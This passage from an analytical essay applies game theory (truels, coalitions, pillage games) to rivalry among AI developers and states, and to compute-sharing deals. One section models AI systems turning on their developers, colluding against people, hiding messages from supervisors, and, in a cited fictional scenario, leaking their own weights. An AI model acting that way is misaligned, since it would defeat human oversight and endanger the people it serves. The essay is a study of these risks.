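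*Stabilizing Power Sharing* (Brams and Kilgour, 2007) models a similar problem with two players, who can either divide a prize or shoot at each other and damage it. A war between AI developers could easily destroy more than 16% of what they were fighting over, so there is probably a deal they would all prefer to war. How much each developer wants a deal depends on what it expects without one. In the race models above, the laggard had the most to gain from an agreement because it would probably lose the race. If the alternative is a truel, the laggard may have the best prospects of the three and will expect a larger share.

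### Who fired?

Everyone in a truel can see who fired, but the source of a cyberattack may be unclear. If a cyberattack destroys one of B's data centres and B has only one serious rival, B has a fairly clear suspect. If B has two rivals, it may retaliate against the wrong one.

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, model a defender that faces several possible attackers. The defender sees imperfect evidence and wants to retaliate only against the culprit. It can make three kinds of mistake: seeing an attack that never happened, overlooking one that did, and blaming the wrong attacker. The intended application is cyberwar between states, but the model does not require the players to be states.

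Their main finding is that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others do too. As an invented example, suppose B's investigators name the right culprit 70% of the time, and B retaliates only when it is at least 60% sure. If A and C are equally likely to attack, evidence against A makes B 70% sure that A did it, so A has to fear retaliation. Now suppose C becomes three times as likely to attack as A. The same evidence makes B only 44% sure that A did it, so A can attack safely. As A attacks more often, C looks less suspicious and becomes bolder too. Wolitzky told MIT News that if the United States always blamed Russia and China first, North Korea and Iran could attack it with impunity.

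Attackers can also frame each other. American authorities said that Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. Baliga and colleagues find that attackers are most likely to imitate a rival that is already aggressive, or one whose attacks are easy to detect and trace. Their model assumes that attackers don't care what happens to one another, but a laggard in a truel gains when the other two fight. It might therefore attack B and frame C, so the danger among three AI rivals is probably greater than the model implies.

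Baliga and colleagues show that reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence, but pursuing too much certainty can weaken it. Suppose B replaces its old methods with a new test that proves who attacked 40% of the time and reveals nothing the other 60%. The test provides better evidence, because B could match its old accuracy by guessing whenever the test failed. But B won't retaliate on a guess, so it now punishes the culprit 40% of the time instead of 70%, and attacking becomes less risky.

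B can partly fix this by committing in advance to how it will respond. The best commitment may mean retaliating less when the evidence is especially unclear, and it does not mean retaliating harder after every attack. Members of a shared project could agree on a standard of proof before any attack, which would also make it harder for a member to stay quiet about an attack that hurt only its rival.

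### Enough to deter two

A state that can identify its attackers also needs enough weapons to deter both. The United States and Russia built their nuclear forces mainly with each other in mind. Their New START treaty of 2010 limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads but did not limit China, which has since been enlarging its arsenal.

A hypothetical example shows why a third nuclear power matters. Suppose a state has 1,000 warheads, half of which would survive an attack by one rival, and it needs 300 survivors to deter that rival. It would have 500, more than enough. If a second rival of equal strength also attacks, and each attack halves the number of surviving warheads, only 250 remain. But the state now needs 300 survivors to deter each rival, or 600 in total, so it would have to start with 2,400 warheads.

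If all three states reason this way, each will see the others' new warheads as a reason to build more. Two states can settle at equal numbers, but three can't each match the other two combined. If all have 1,000 warheads, each faces 2,000, and any state that builds up to 2,000 leaves each of the others facing 3,000.

But deterrence doesn't require matching numbers if enough weapons are well hidden. If neither rival can find a state's submarines, a joint attack destroys no more of them than a single attack would. The state still needs more warheads than it would against one rival, because after retaliating against one it must have enough left to deter the other. A third arsenal can also discourage a first strike, for the same reason that C hesitates to shoot B. A state that disarmed one rival would have used up many of its own weapons and would still have to face the other.

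Backup data centres raise a similar problem. Suppose B has five sites and one rival has a 50% chance of destroying each, independently of the rest. The chance of losing all five is about 3%. If a second rival with the same ability attacks too, each site has a 75% chance of being destroyed, and the chance of losing all five rises to 24%. B would need 12 sites to bring the chance of losing them all back to about 3%. Whether B should pay for the extra seven depends on how likely its two rivals are to attack together.

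## Could two members combine against the third?

Two members of a shared-control agreement can use their votes to get rid of the third without attacking anyone, or to extort it. Aarne and Petrie warn that two of three members could refuse to extend the rules in everyone's chips in order to "make demands of the third".

If A and B carried out that threat, their own chips would lock down along with C's, and both would lose heavily. If they instead refused to sign C's training jobs while approving each other's, they would lose almost nothing, and C couldn't use the lock to retaliate.

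Aarne and Petrie suggest that members might collude in this way over a political dispute or to make a leading AI state share its technology. In the second case, the target would be the strongest member.

### Being expelled or being blocked

A 3-of-3 rule prevents two members from expelling the third, but it also lets any member block the other two. Suppose the shared compute is worth 12 a year, or 4 to each member. Under a 2-of-3 rule, two members can cut out the third and get 6 each. Under a 3-of-3 rule nobody is cut out, but suppose disputes leave the chips idle a quarter of the time, so each member gets 3. If a member is sure that some pair will form under 2-of-3 and has a one-in-three chance of being left out, it expects 4 on average, which is more than the 3 it would get under 3-of-3. It should insist on 3-of-3 only if it thinks its chance of being left out is above one half.

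That fits Aarne and Petrie's remark that states might accept being outvoted if they were uncertain enough about which of them it would happen to. But averages understate the problem if the expelled member also loses its security, because getting 6 in good years wouldn't make up for that loss.

Aarne and Petrie discuss two ways to make votes harder to aim at one member, though each leaves a gap:

- A lock could check only that a chip is close to an approved server. The server's owner could then decide where chips may run but couldn't single out particular devices. However, if all of C's chips are in C's territory, A and B only have to refuse servers there.
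- A "ratchet" would let new rules be more permissive but never stricter, so A and B couldn't write a restriction that hurts only C. But the members couldn't respond to a newly discovered danger either.

A and B might not want to expel C, because each would then face the other without a third member.

### The partner who would be next

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin study this problem in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), a version of which they published in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*. They consider groups such as military juntas, where no outside authority enforces promises. Each member has fixed power, and a group can take control if it has more than a set share of the power of everyone still in the game. A group that can take control is *self-enforcing* if no smaller group inside it could then take control in the same way and be self-enforcing itself. A single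 member is always self-enforcing because nobody is left to expel it.

The definition ignores threats from groups that would go on to expel one of their own members. Suppose A has a power of 3, B has 4 and C has 5, and a group needs a simple majority, meaning more than 6 of the 12. Any two members have enough to expel the third. But if B and C expel A, C has 5 of the remaining 9 and can then expel B, so B refuses to join. For the same reason, A refuses to join either B, which would have 4 of 7, or C, which would have 5 of 8, so no pair forms and all three stay.

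Acemoglu and colleagues find that, under simple majority rule, groups of three can be self-enforcing, but groups of two are not unless their members are exactly equal. They therefore expect three-person juntas to be more common than two-person ones.

Now suppose a group needs more than two thirds of the power to expel a member. B and C together have 9 of 12, which is enough to expel A. C would then have only 5 of the remaining 9, or 56%, so it couldn't go on to expel B. The stricter rule therefore gives B a reason to help expel A, because B would be safe from C afterward.

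The table shows what happens at other thresholds, assuming that the survivors divide the gains in proportion to their power. Each therefore prefers the weaker of two possible partners.

| A group needs more than | Pairs that can take control and last | Who is expelled |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | Nobody |
| 56% | B and C | A |
| 58% | A and B, or B and C | C, because B prefers A as a partner |
| 60% | B and C | A |
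| 65% | A and C, or B and C | B, because C prefers A as a partner |
| Two thirds | B and C | A |
| 75% | None | Nobody |

Here, a stricter voting rule protects the weaker member of the pair but often leaves the weakest of the three worse off, even though people usually think of stricter rules as protecting the weak. A is safe from expulsion at any threshold of 75% or higher, because no pair can reach it.

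The result depends on how power is distributed. If all three members have 4, a simple majority rule no longer holds them together. Any two have 8 of the 12 and can expel the third. Each then has exactly half of the remaining power and can't expel the other, which removes the fear that kept pairs from forming. Requiring more than two thirds to expel a member solves this, since any two members have exactly two thirds.

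A stricter rule also helps if one member has more than half the power. With powers of 2, 3 and 7, the strongest member can expel both of the others under a simple majority. If expulsion takes more than two thirds of the power, it needs a partner to expel anyone. But it could then expel that partner on its own, because it would hold 7 of the remaining 9 or 10 units of power. Neither of the others will therefore help it, so all three stay.

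Members can't choose a safe threshold until they know how power is divided among them and how large an advantage a member needs to win. In the 3-4-5 case, a simple majority protects A only because C could expel B, with 5 against 4, once A was gone. If C would risk that only with an advantage of more than 25%, B is safe with C and the two can expel A. Rival developers would struggle to measure each other's strength that accurately, so A shouldn't rely much on this protection.

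### When partners can trust each other

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that members look far ahead and can't make binding promises to one another. Secured chips could make such promises possible, which would have drawbacks as well as benefits for the third member.

In a later paper on juntas, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin compare weak institutions with strong ones. With strong institutions, the smallest group that can win takes power. With weak ones, the ruling group is larger, because members keep others around as protection. This suggests that a technology that makes developers' promises believable also helps two of them combine against the third. In the 3-4-5 case, A and B together have 7 of the 12 units of power, so if B could bind itself never to expel A, they could safely expel C.

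A 2-of-3 key rule has a very similar effect. It depends on the number of keys, not the strength of the members, so members are always equal under it. After A and B expel C, every job still needs two signatures, so both must sign. Expelling C is therefore safe for them, because neither can run the chips without the other, however much stronger B may be.

A might still hesitate to help B expel C if it doubts the lock. Suppose B hosts the data centre, and A and C together could stop B from seizing it. Once C is gone, A has only the lock to protect it from B.

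Short-sighted members may also help expel another member even if they expect to be expelled later themselves. The political economist Gordon Tullock thought that juntas tend to shrink until one person rules, and Acemoglu and colleagues find that he is right if the members care little enough about the future. In the 3-4-5 case, B has a third of the project while all three stay. If B and C expel A, B's share rises to four ninths until C expels B too. If B values each year 20% less than the one before, it gains from joining C as long as C waits more than about six years to expel it. A chief executive or president who expects to leave office before then may not mind the later loss.

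Acemoglu and colleagues find that junta members may even try to weaken themselves so that the others will keep them. Suppose a fourth developer, D, joins A, B and C with a power of 10, and control needs a simple majority. A, B and C have 12 of the 22 units between them, so they can expel D, and none of them would then risk expulsion by the other two. No two of them would side with D, because D would have more than half the power in that group and could expel them both. But if D had cut its power to 4.5, then A, B and D would be the group with the least total power that could last, and they would expel C instead.

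An AI leader could try this by handing over some of its chips, which the others could count. Giving up model weights would be much less convincing, since the leader might have kept a copy.

### Three gladiators

Expulsion has cost nothing so far. If fighting weakens the winner, members with powers of 3, 4 and 5 behave quite differently.

Imagine that the three members are gladiators with strengths of 3, 4 and 5, and on each turn one of them has to pick a fight. The weaker fighter dies, and the stronger one's strength falls by the amount the weaker one had. If 5 fights 3, it survives with a strength of 2 and then loses to 4. If 5 fights 4, it is left with 1 and loses to 3. If 4 fights 3, it is also left with 1 and loses to 5. Whoever stays out of the first fight wins. The gladiator who moves first can't win, but it can choose which of the others does, which makes it a *kingmaker*.

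If the gladiators could decline to fight, none would want to start, because the bystander benefits when the other two attack each other, as in the truel. The losses from fighting therefore help to deter attacks.

Two members could avoid this problem by attacking together. Suppose members with strengths 4 and 5 kill a member with strength 3, and lose 3 units of strength between them. If the stronger attacker loses two units and the weaker loses one, both end up with 3. Neither could then attack the other without dying too, so they can coexist. With any other division of the losses, one would be stronger and could kill the other. Two developers might likewise equalize their strength by moving chips from the stronger partner to the weaker one before attacking the third. The third should therefore watch for the other two evening out their compute.

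A kingmaker can also protect an agreement. Suppose C has fallen too far behind to win, but A and B each need its signature. C could promise to sign with whichever one keeps the project shared, and threaten that if either refuses, it will help the other. But C could also sign with whichever one offers it more.

### When do all three keep something?

In *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1986) model countries whose leaders want more resources but care first about survival. The countries compete for one divisible resource that also measures their power, an assumption they state plainly in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*. A set of countries has *system stability* if none of them faces losing its sovereignty. *Resource stability* also requires that each country be able to keep the resources it has.

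In this theory, a country survives if some group needs it to win, so three countries can all survive as long as none has more than half the resources. Countries A, B and C, with 3, 4 and 5 units, meet this condition, but they may not keep everything they own. If B and C threaten A, A can give one unit to C, leaving A with 2, B with 4 and C with 6.

C now has exactly half of the resources. If C joined B in attacking A and gained anything, it would have more than half and could overpower B next, so B won't agree. If B took all of A's resources, C would have no reason to help. A and B together only match C, so they can't attack it either. All three can keep what they have, but A had to give up a third of its resources to make this possible.

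Pillage games, which Jordan (2006) introduced in *Pillage and property*, are harsher. Any group can rob a weaker group without loss or risk, and anyone who neither gains nor loses stays neutral. In the last example, B could take A's remaining 2 units, and C wouldn't defend A because C would lose nothing.

*Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games* (Rowat and Kerber, 2014) works out which divisions survive this among three players. The answer depends on what makes a group powerful.

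If wealth is power, all three keep something only when one has half and the others have a quarter each. The two weaker players can't rob each other because they are equal, and together they only match the strongest. If the strongest helped one of them rob the other and took any of the proceeds, it would have more than half and could take the rest. (It is also stable for one player to have everything, or for two to have half each.)

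If any two players can always beat the third, regardless of wealth, then two of them split everything equally and the third gets nothing. Suppose A and B have half each, and C offers A 60% to switch sides. A should refuse, because if it accepted, B could offer C an even split and A would end up with nothing. The model doesn't predict which two will combine.

This is the pillage game most like a 2-of-3 key rule, and its result matches the one for equal members in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues. The two models treat conflict very differently, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that deciding control by number of members is bad for the third member. Neither model includes courts, though, and if all three companies were in one country, an excluded company could sue.

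The answer depends heavily on how wealth translates into power. Rowat and Kerber also found that if power grows with the square root of wealth, so that each extra unit of wealth adds less power, all three can coexist when the richest has two thirds and the others have a sixth each. Jordan proved that under one formula that combines a coalition's size with its wealth, there is no stable set of divisions. Nobody knows how chips, weights and engineers translate into power over a rival, so members couldn't use these figures to set their shares.

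Political scientists disagree about whether a system of three powers is safe. Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, shows that systems of two to five states can be stable, and that three-state systems are the most stable in one well-defined sense. Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, argues from history that systems of three great powers are more warlike than those with two or with many. His cases are the successor kingdoms of Alexander's empire in the third century BC, China's Three Kingdoms, and the last decades of China's Northern and Southern Dynasties.

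They may both be right, because states can survive for a long time while threatening and fighting one another. Three little-known cases can't show how warlike such systems usually are. Still, developers joining a shared project would want more than a guarantee that all of them would survive.

Motin also finds that the two weaker powers usually ally against the strongest, and that when one power suddenly declines, the others race to prey on it. The 3-4-5 case suggests why they would hurry. If an accident cut B's power from 4 to 1, C would have 5 of the remaining 9 and could dominate the other two. A would have a strong reason to take B's remaining power before C did.

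### When one member grows quickly

The same thing can happen without an accident if C grows faster than the others. In the 3-4-5 case, C has more than half the power once it passes 7, assuming A and B don't grow. At 10% growth a year, that would take about three and a half years. If C's power doubled every year, it would take less than six months.

A and B can expel C before then, since together they start with 7 of the 12 units, and C's growth gives them a reason to act early. At first A has no reason to help, because B could expel it next. But if B gives A half a unit, they have 3.5 each and neither can expel the other. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose add growth and preventive war to the balance-of-power theory in a later book.

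C could reassure A and B by sharing what it gains. Suppose it has reached 7, with A and B still on 3 and 4. If it gives them half of any further growth, it will stay at half the total and never be able to overpower them both. But this runs into the commitment problem again, because C would get ahead if it stopped sharing even briefly. The members would need to build the transfers into the agreement, for example by having the chips' licences release new compute to C only when A and B receive theirs.

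Each member holds one of three voting keys regardless of its power, so under a 2-of-3 rule A and B can outvote C whether C's power is 5 or 50. This protects A and B while the locks hold. But if C is growing fast and expects them to expel it, it has a reason to break the locks first, and its growth makes it better able to do so.

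## Who are the three parties in AI, and do the models fit them?

In the models of three-party conflict, each player has a known strength, and in most of them players can eliminate one another. Real developers draw their strength from different sources, and some would be almost impossible to eliminate. The answers also change if one of the three parties is a government or an AI system acting for itself.

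### Three companies

A company's power over its rivals comes from its chips, its models, its researchers and the money to pay for them. In a truel, the two weaker players often target the strongest, so it matters whether one company is clearly ahead.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the index, reports in *Data Insights* that the model led on maths but not on software engineering. On the coding index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 62, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 54. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* now lists a newer release, GPT-6.2 Astra, so these rankings are already out of date.

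Leads are also short. GPT-4 topped the Epoch index for about a year, but the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top is about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Those changes can include a company's new model replacing its own older one. Globaia, a website that charts the same index, counts 12 changes from one company to another since GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

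So the idea that two weaker players will aim at the strongest fits three companies badly. If an attack took six months to prepare, its target might no longer be ahead. (The scores only cover models that outsiders can test, and a company may have a much better one in house.)

Rivals would also struggle to eliminate a company by attacking it. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A company that lost every copy of its model but kept its chips could start again from an open-weight model.

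Expulsion is a more realistic threat, because companies have legal ways to do it. Two of the three could merge, or share their research only with each other. The third would still exist, but it might never catch up. Antitrust law could stop some of these deals.

### The United States, China and a third bloc

States compete with chips and models too, but they also have armed forces. Neither the US nor China could eliminate the other without risking nuclear retaliation, so losing would probably mean falling far behind and having to accept the winner's terms.

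A third bloc might include the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Its AI models would be weaker, but its companies make many of the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so it could slow down either of the other two.

The balance-of-power theory, in which a state survives if some group can't win without it, fits this trio fairly well. Suppose the US has 5 units of power, China has 4 and the bloc has 2. None of them has more than half of the 11 units, and the bloc can give either of the others a majority, so all three should survive. If the US had 7 units instead, it would have more than half of the new total of 13 and wouldn't need the bloc.

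However, the bloc is made up of several governments, and the US or China could win some of them over separately. It would also be hard to tell who has more than half of the compute. Epoch AI reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

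The truel fits states less well because Amengual and Toral assume that a player is equally accurate against every opponent. The US can hurt China by restricting chip exports, but China can't hurt the US in the same way.

### Two companies and their government

A government has the law, the police and the army, while the companies have the models and the people who know how to build them. The government can end a company's independence by nationalising it or forcing it to merge. A company would have no comparable power over the government unless it had an AI that could overcome the state.

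This resembles the earlier case with powers of 2, 3 and 7, where the strongest member could expel both others under a simple majority. The companies are safe only while the government has a reason to keep them independent, such as needing their engineers to cooperate.

The government can also act as a referee, which the truel doesn't have. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is difficult beyond a state's borders. Opponents of regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. A government racing a foreign rival might therefore tolerate a lot of danger at home and favour whichever company seems most likely to win.

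Expulsion is again the prediction that holds up best, with the government as one of the two parties that push out the third. If the government decided to give one company's chips to the other, the company that lost them could only turn to the courts.

### Two developers and their AI systems

The last trio is much more speculative, because it treats two developers' AI systems as a party with goals of its own. An AI's power would come from the chips it runs on, the networks it can reach and how much people rely on it. Its developer can delete it, unless it has copied itself somewhere else. The AI systems also might not be a single party. If each developer's AI acted for itself, there would be four parties.

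Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein model humanity and one AI as players that can each attack the other or leave it alone. Each gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack.

The result changes if the AI needs its developer to keep its chips running. In one extension of the model, peace with the developer is worth 4,000 to the AI and a lone attack only 1,500, which turns the game into a stag hunt. Once the AI can keep its chips running without the developer, a lone attack is worth 5,000 again, and the AI does better by attacking, no matter what the developer does. The numbers are invented, but they show how peace could hold at first and fail later.

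A rival developer strengthens the early peace between a developer and its AI. An AI that crippled its own developer might be overpowered by the rival's AI, and a developer that shut down its AI might lose the race. As in the truel, each has a reason not to attack because a third party would benefit. But these games have only two players, and the rival appears only as a change to the payoffs.

Some people hope to control AIs by setting them against each other. If the AIs don't share human goals, they probably don't share each other's either, so each might be willing to report the other's plots. The main objection is that the AIs could bargain with each other much better than people could bargain with either of them. They could exchange offers faster, hide messages from their supervisors and perhaps check promises by reading each other's code. If people offered one AI a reward for loyalty,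 the other could offer it more.

Supporters of this objection compare the AIs to colonial powers that hated each other but still united against the people whose land they wanted. Critics reply that colonial powers often fought each other, and that some Native American peoples did better than others partly because of which power they sided with. They also expect some AIs to share human goals to a degree and side with people. Another reply is that an AI can't plot if it handles each request separately and remembers nothing afterwards. That may be true of simple AI services, but the argument is weaker for agents that work for long periods and can message each other.

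The theory of self-enforcing coalitions suggests that two AIs would ally against people only if neither expected the other to turn on it afterwards. Reading each other's code might remove that fear. But if one AI was about to become much stronger, the weaker one might want people to keep some power as protection.

In one fictional scenario of how the bargaining might go, set mainly in 2027, three American companies are about a month apart in AI development. The leader's AI turns against its developer, lets Chinese hackers steal its weights and allies with China's best AI. The other two companies merge, and the US government transfers most of the leader's chips to them. Eventually three AIs divide the resources of space: half for the Chinese AI, a quarter for the runaway AI and a quarter for an American AI that acts for people.

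This is the only division that Rowat and Kerber found stable when wealth is power and all three players keep something. In the scenario, though, the reason for it is that the Chinese AI has more chips and stronger backers. The AIs also design a new AI to enforce the deal. Until it is running, they cooperate because none can win alone, and a sudden advance by one could end that cooperation. The scenario's author thinks the deal could also plausibly collapse.

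### What a gunfight leaves out

A player who is hit in a truel can't shoot back, but an attack might only delay a developer, because it can keep copies of its weights in several places. In the earlier example, C gained by killing B if the prize was worth more than 1.5, because only A could return fire. If B could also retaliate, with its two-thirds chance of hitting, C would escape both only 2/9 of the time, and the prize would have to be worth more than 4.5. But C might also survive being hit, so it would have less reason to fear retaliation.

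A developer could also gain from attacking a rival without eliminating it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that operations less ambitious than stealing weights could still erase a large part of a developer's lead. When the top developer changes every few weeks, a two-month delay could be enough to change the ranking.

Developers keep improving, unlike players in a truel, whose accuracy is fixed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research also advances, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Whenever the more advanced AI is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In the more cautious equilibrium, a firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader goes only a certain distance beyond safety research,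 then waits for the research or its rival to catch up.

Players in a truel usually want as few rivals left as possible. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model have less reason to eliminate each other, because they can also share the benefits of AI. Fudenberg and Koh assume that an advance helps the firm that makes it more than it hurts the other. For example, if an advance raises a firm's profits by 35% and cuts its rival's by 10%, both firms' profits rise by about 22% when each makes one. States may have more reason than these firms to eliminate rivals, because military power depends on being ahead.

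The risk of a disaster that would hurt everyone can also lead rivals to slow down. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 20% a year if they race, and by 10% if they keep pace with safety research. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, both do better by keeping pace once that risk is above 10% a year, though they may still race out of distrust. In the model, firms race when the danger is low and hold back when it is high, and either can happen in between. Holding back is harder if firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

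A third firm would probably make restraint harder. The danger depends on the most advanced AI, so two firms that slow down gain little safety if the third overtakes them.

Shared danger doesn't always help, though. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), a lab compares launching first with following:

- The leader gets (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*.
- The follower gets *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

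*V* is the value of the AI, *S* is the follower's share, π is the chance that the launch is safe, *D* is the loss from a disaster and *I* is the cost of launching. The leader and the follower suffer the same expected loss from a disaster, so that loss doesn't affect which role a lab prefers. A lab would rather lead than follow whenever *V* is above *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π). If *I* is 1, *S* is 20% and π is 50%, that threshold is about 3.3, however large *D* is. But if *D* is 10, the leader doesn't break even until *V* reaches 15.

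In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the danger doesn't affect the decision to launch, because a lab that waits expects its rival to launch anyway. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that pauses can benefit from its rival's wish to avoid a disaster.

### Races with more than two developers

Few formal models include three or more AI developers, and those that do are mostly about whether the developers cut corners.

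*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models teams that work either safely or unsafely. Unsafe teams work *s* times as fast, but risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. When the race is short and the prize is large, everyone is better off working safely if the chance of disaster is above 1 − 1/*s*. But with two teams, safe work becomes the norm only if that chance is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, teams work unsafely even though they would all be better off working safely.

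With more teams, this problem arises across a wider range of risks, and safe work no longer becomes the norm anywhere in that range without regulation. A bigger group is more likely to include someone who cuts corners and wins. If each rival has a 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one will is 20% for a team with one rival and 59% for a team with four. So although a third player can discourage attacks in a truel, extra rivals may make developers more careless.

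In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the companies in a similar race. With three companies, each earns about 0.33 in a round if all are safe. If one cuts corners, it earns 1.71 and the others earn 0.14 each. If all three cut corners, each earns 1.33. The payoffs depend on how many rivals make each choice, "not on their identities", so a company can't single out one rival to hurt.

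Adding companies had no consistent effect in the experiment, because behaviour depended on which language model was playing. Some models could recall the rules but made mistakes in keeping track of the race or calculating payoffs. The results are therefore weak evidence about how real companies would behave.

Neither of these models lets a developer attack a rival, seize shared facilities or form a coalition. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* comes closer, because any two labs can make a deal that immediately raises the value of both their projects. With only a few labs, partners and violations are easier to spot, though each deal still takes effort to arrange and verify. These are deals to cooperate, so they don't show when two labs would combine to expel a third.

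## What have existing arrangements between rivals shown?

As of early December 2026, no rival frontier developers appear to be sharing control of compute or weights, but they depend on one another. SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, rents data centres to Anthropic and Google. Microsoft has long-term rights to OpenAI's models and is free to build competing ones. OpenAI supplies models to a coding tool that SpaceX owns. These contracts are some of the closest available evidence of how AI developers behave when a rival has something they need.

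Two recent data-centre ventures have several members, but the members aren't rival frontier developers. ITPro's *Nokia and Nscale team up on new Nordic AI compute consortium* describes a plan to link sites across the Nordic and Baltic countries to train frontier models. The consortium's founders supply networks, cloud computing and batteries. Business Standard's *Anthropic, Macquarie and GIC form partnership to build AI data centres* (2026) reports on a venture between Anthropic and investors, who may want a say in how their money is spent but have no competing models to protect.

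### Pledges without keys

In September, Amodei called for a joint slowdown in three steps, the first of which would place outside evaluators inside each company. Holland & Knight explain that the evaluators would have much the same access as employees to the company's systems, training and safety practices. This could make cheating easier to catch. But each company would keep its own chips and weights, and could still run them without a rival's consent.

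thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from Anthropic's share prospectus that the company will accept evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. A developer in a stag hunt would behave this way, because restraint pays only if the others show it too. But a developer that wanted to race, and expected someone else to refuse, could safely make the same offer.

The White House accord of 29 September doesn't share control either. According to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter article critical of the accord, the 308-word text asks each of the six signatories to monitor its models, give an internal team the power to check them, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the process. The original text had no deadlines or penalties, though the signatories have since agreed on some dates. All of these controls operate within a single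 company, so Google and OpenAI get no vote on each other's training runs.

### Renting from a rival

In May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX had bought Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February, so it was also Anthropic's competitor. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026).

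The companies then expanded the deal. Anthropic's prospectus, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, puts the total at up to $120.5 billion. Payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December.

Anthropic has only a contract for chips in SpaceX's custody. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that neither side can cancel until initial periods end in January and March 2027. Cancelling then takes 90 days' notice, so the deal could end no earlier than around the end of April for some of the capacity and the end of June for the rest. This arrangement is a bit like a three-month chip licence, except that a chip stops by itself when its licence expires, whereas only the contract and the courts would keep SpaceX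 from switching the machines off early.

After the deal became public, Musk wrote that SpaceX also had the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) calls this a kill-switch clause. It wasn't in the press release, and Euronews (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed whether it is in the contract.

Here the host claims to have the kill switch, whereas in the joint projects described earlier the switch was meant to restrain the host. Willison presumes that Musk himself would decide what counts as harm, which could easily cause a dispute. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that Musk used those words in February to attack Anthropic's model, Claude.

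A host can also gain an advantage without switching anything off. Shishene Jing, who worked on the US Federal Trade Commission's investigation of the AI industry, argues that a compute supplier can learn its customer's research priorities and when the customer trains models. The supplier could also slow the service or raise prices at a critical moment. Jing thinks the possibility alone may change how the customer behaves.

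SpaceX hasn't publicly moved to end the deal. On 11 November, an unconfirmed account of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts suggested that the contract would end by mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. Infobae says there were no reports of a cancellation notice.

SpaceX has a strong financial reason to keep renting compute to its rival. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* reports that the Colossus data centre was using less than half its capacity in 2025. In August 2026, Musk temporarily renamed a staff group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". An analyst quoted in the same article says that renting out compute earns SpaceX much more than Grok does.

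In the seizure inequality used earlier, *g* is how much more valuable the shared assets become when the host controls them alone. For SpaceX, *g* currently seems to be below 1, because the company earns more from renting out the chips than it could from using them. This could change if Grok improved. Gizmodo quotes Musk as saying that SpaceX, not Anthropic, asked for the short lease, so SpaceX may have wanted to be able to take the chips back in that case.

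Anthropic is also exposed. At the full rate, it will pay SpaceX $9.3 billion a quarter, more than the $5.6 billion it spent on all its compute in the second quarter of 2026. Its main protection is having other suppliers, a commercial version of spreading a project across several sites. It rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, mostly under contracts that can't be cancelled without a serious breach, and it has begun leasing chips and data-centre space more directly.

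Some of the suppliers also depend on each other. Daily Pakistan's *Google, Anthropic commit Billions to SpaceX as Musk expands AI Empire* reports that Google pays SpaceX about $920 million a month for around 110,000 chips, and that either company can give 90 days' notice of termination after 31 December 2026. Among these three rivals, SpaceX therefore supplies both Google and Anthropic, and Google also supplies Anthropic.

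If SpaceX and Google both stopped supplying Anthropic with compute, the result would resemble an expulsion. There is no sign that they have considered it. Both would lose a very large customer, and Google would also damage its own investment in Anthropic. Anthropic's payments give the other two a reason to keep it in business, and the models of expulsion mostly leave out this incentive.

### Two companies with rights to the same models

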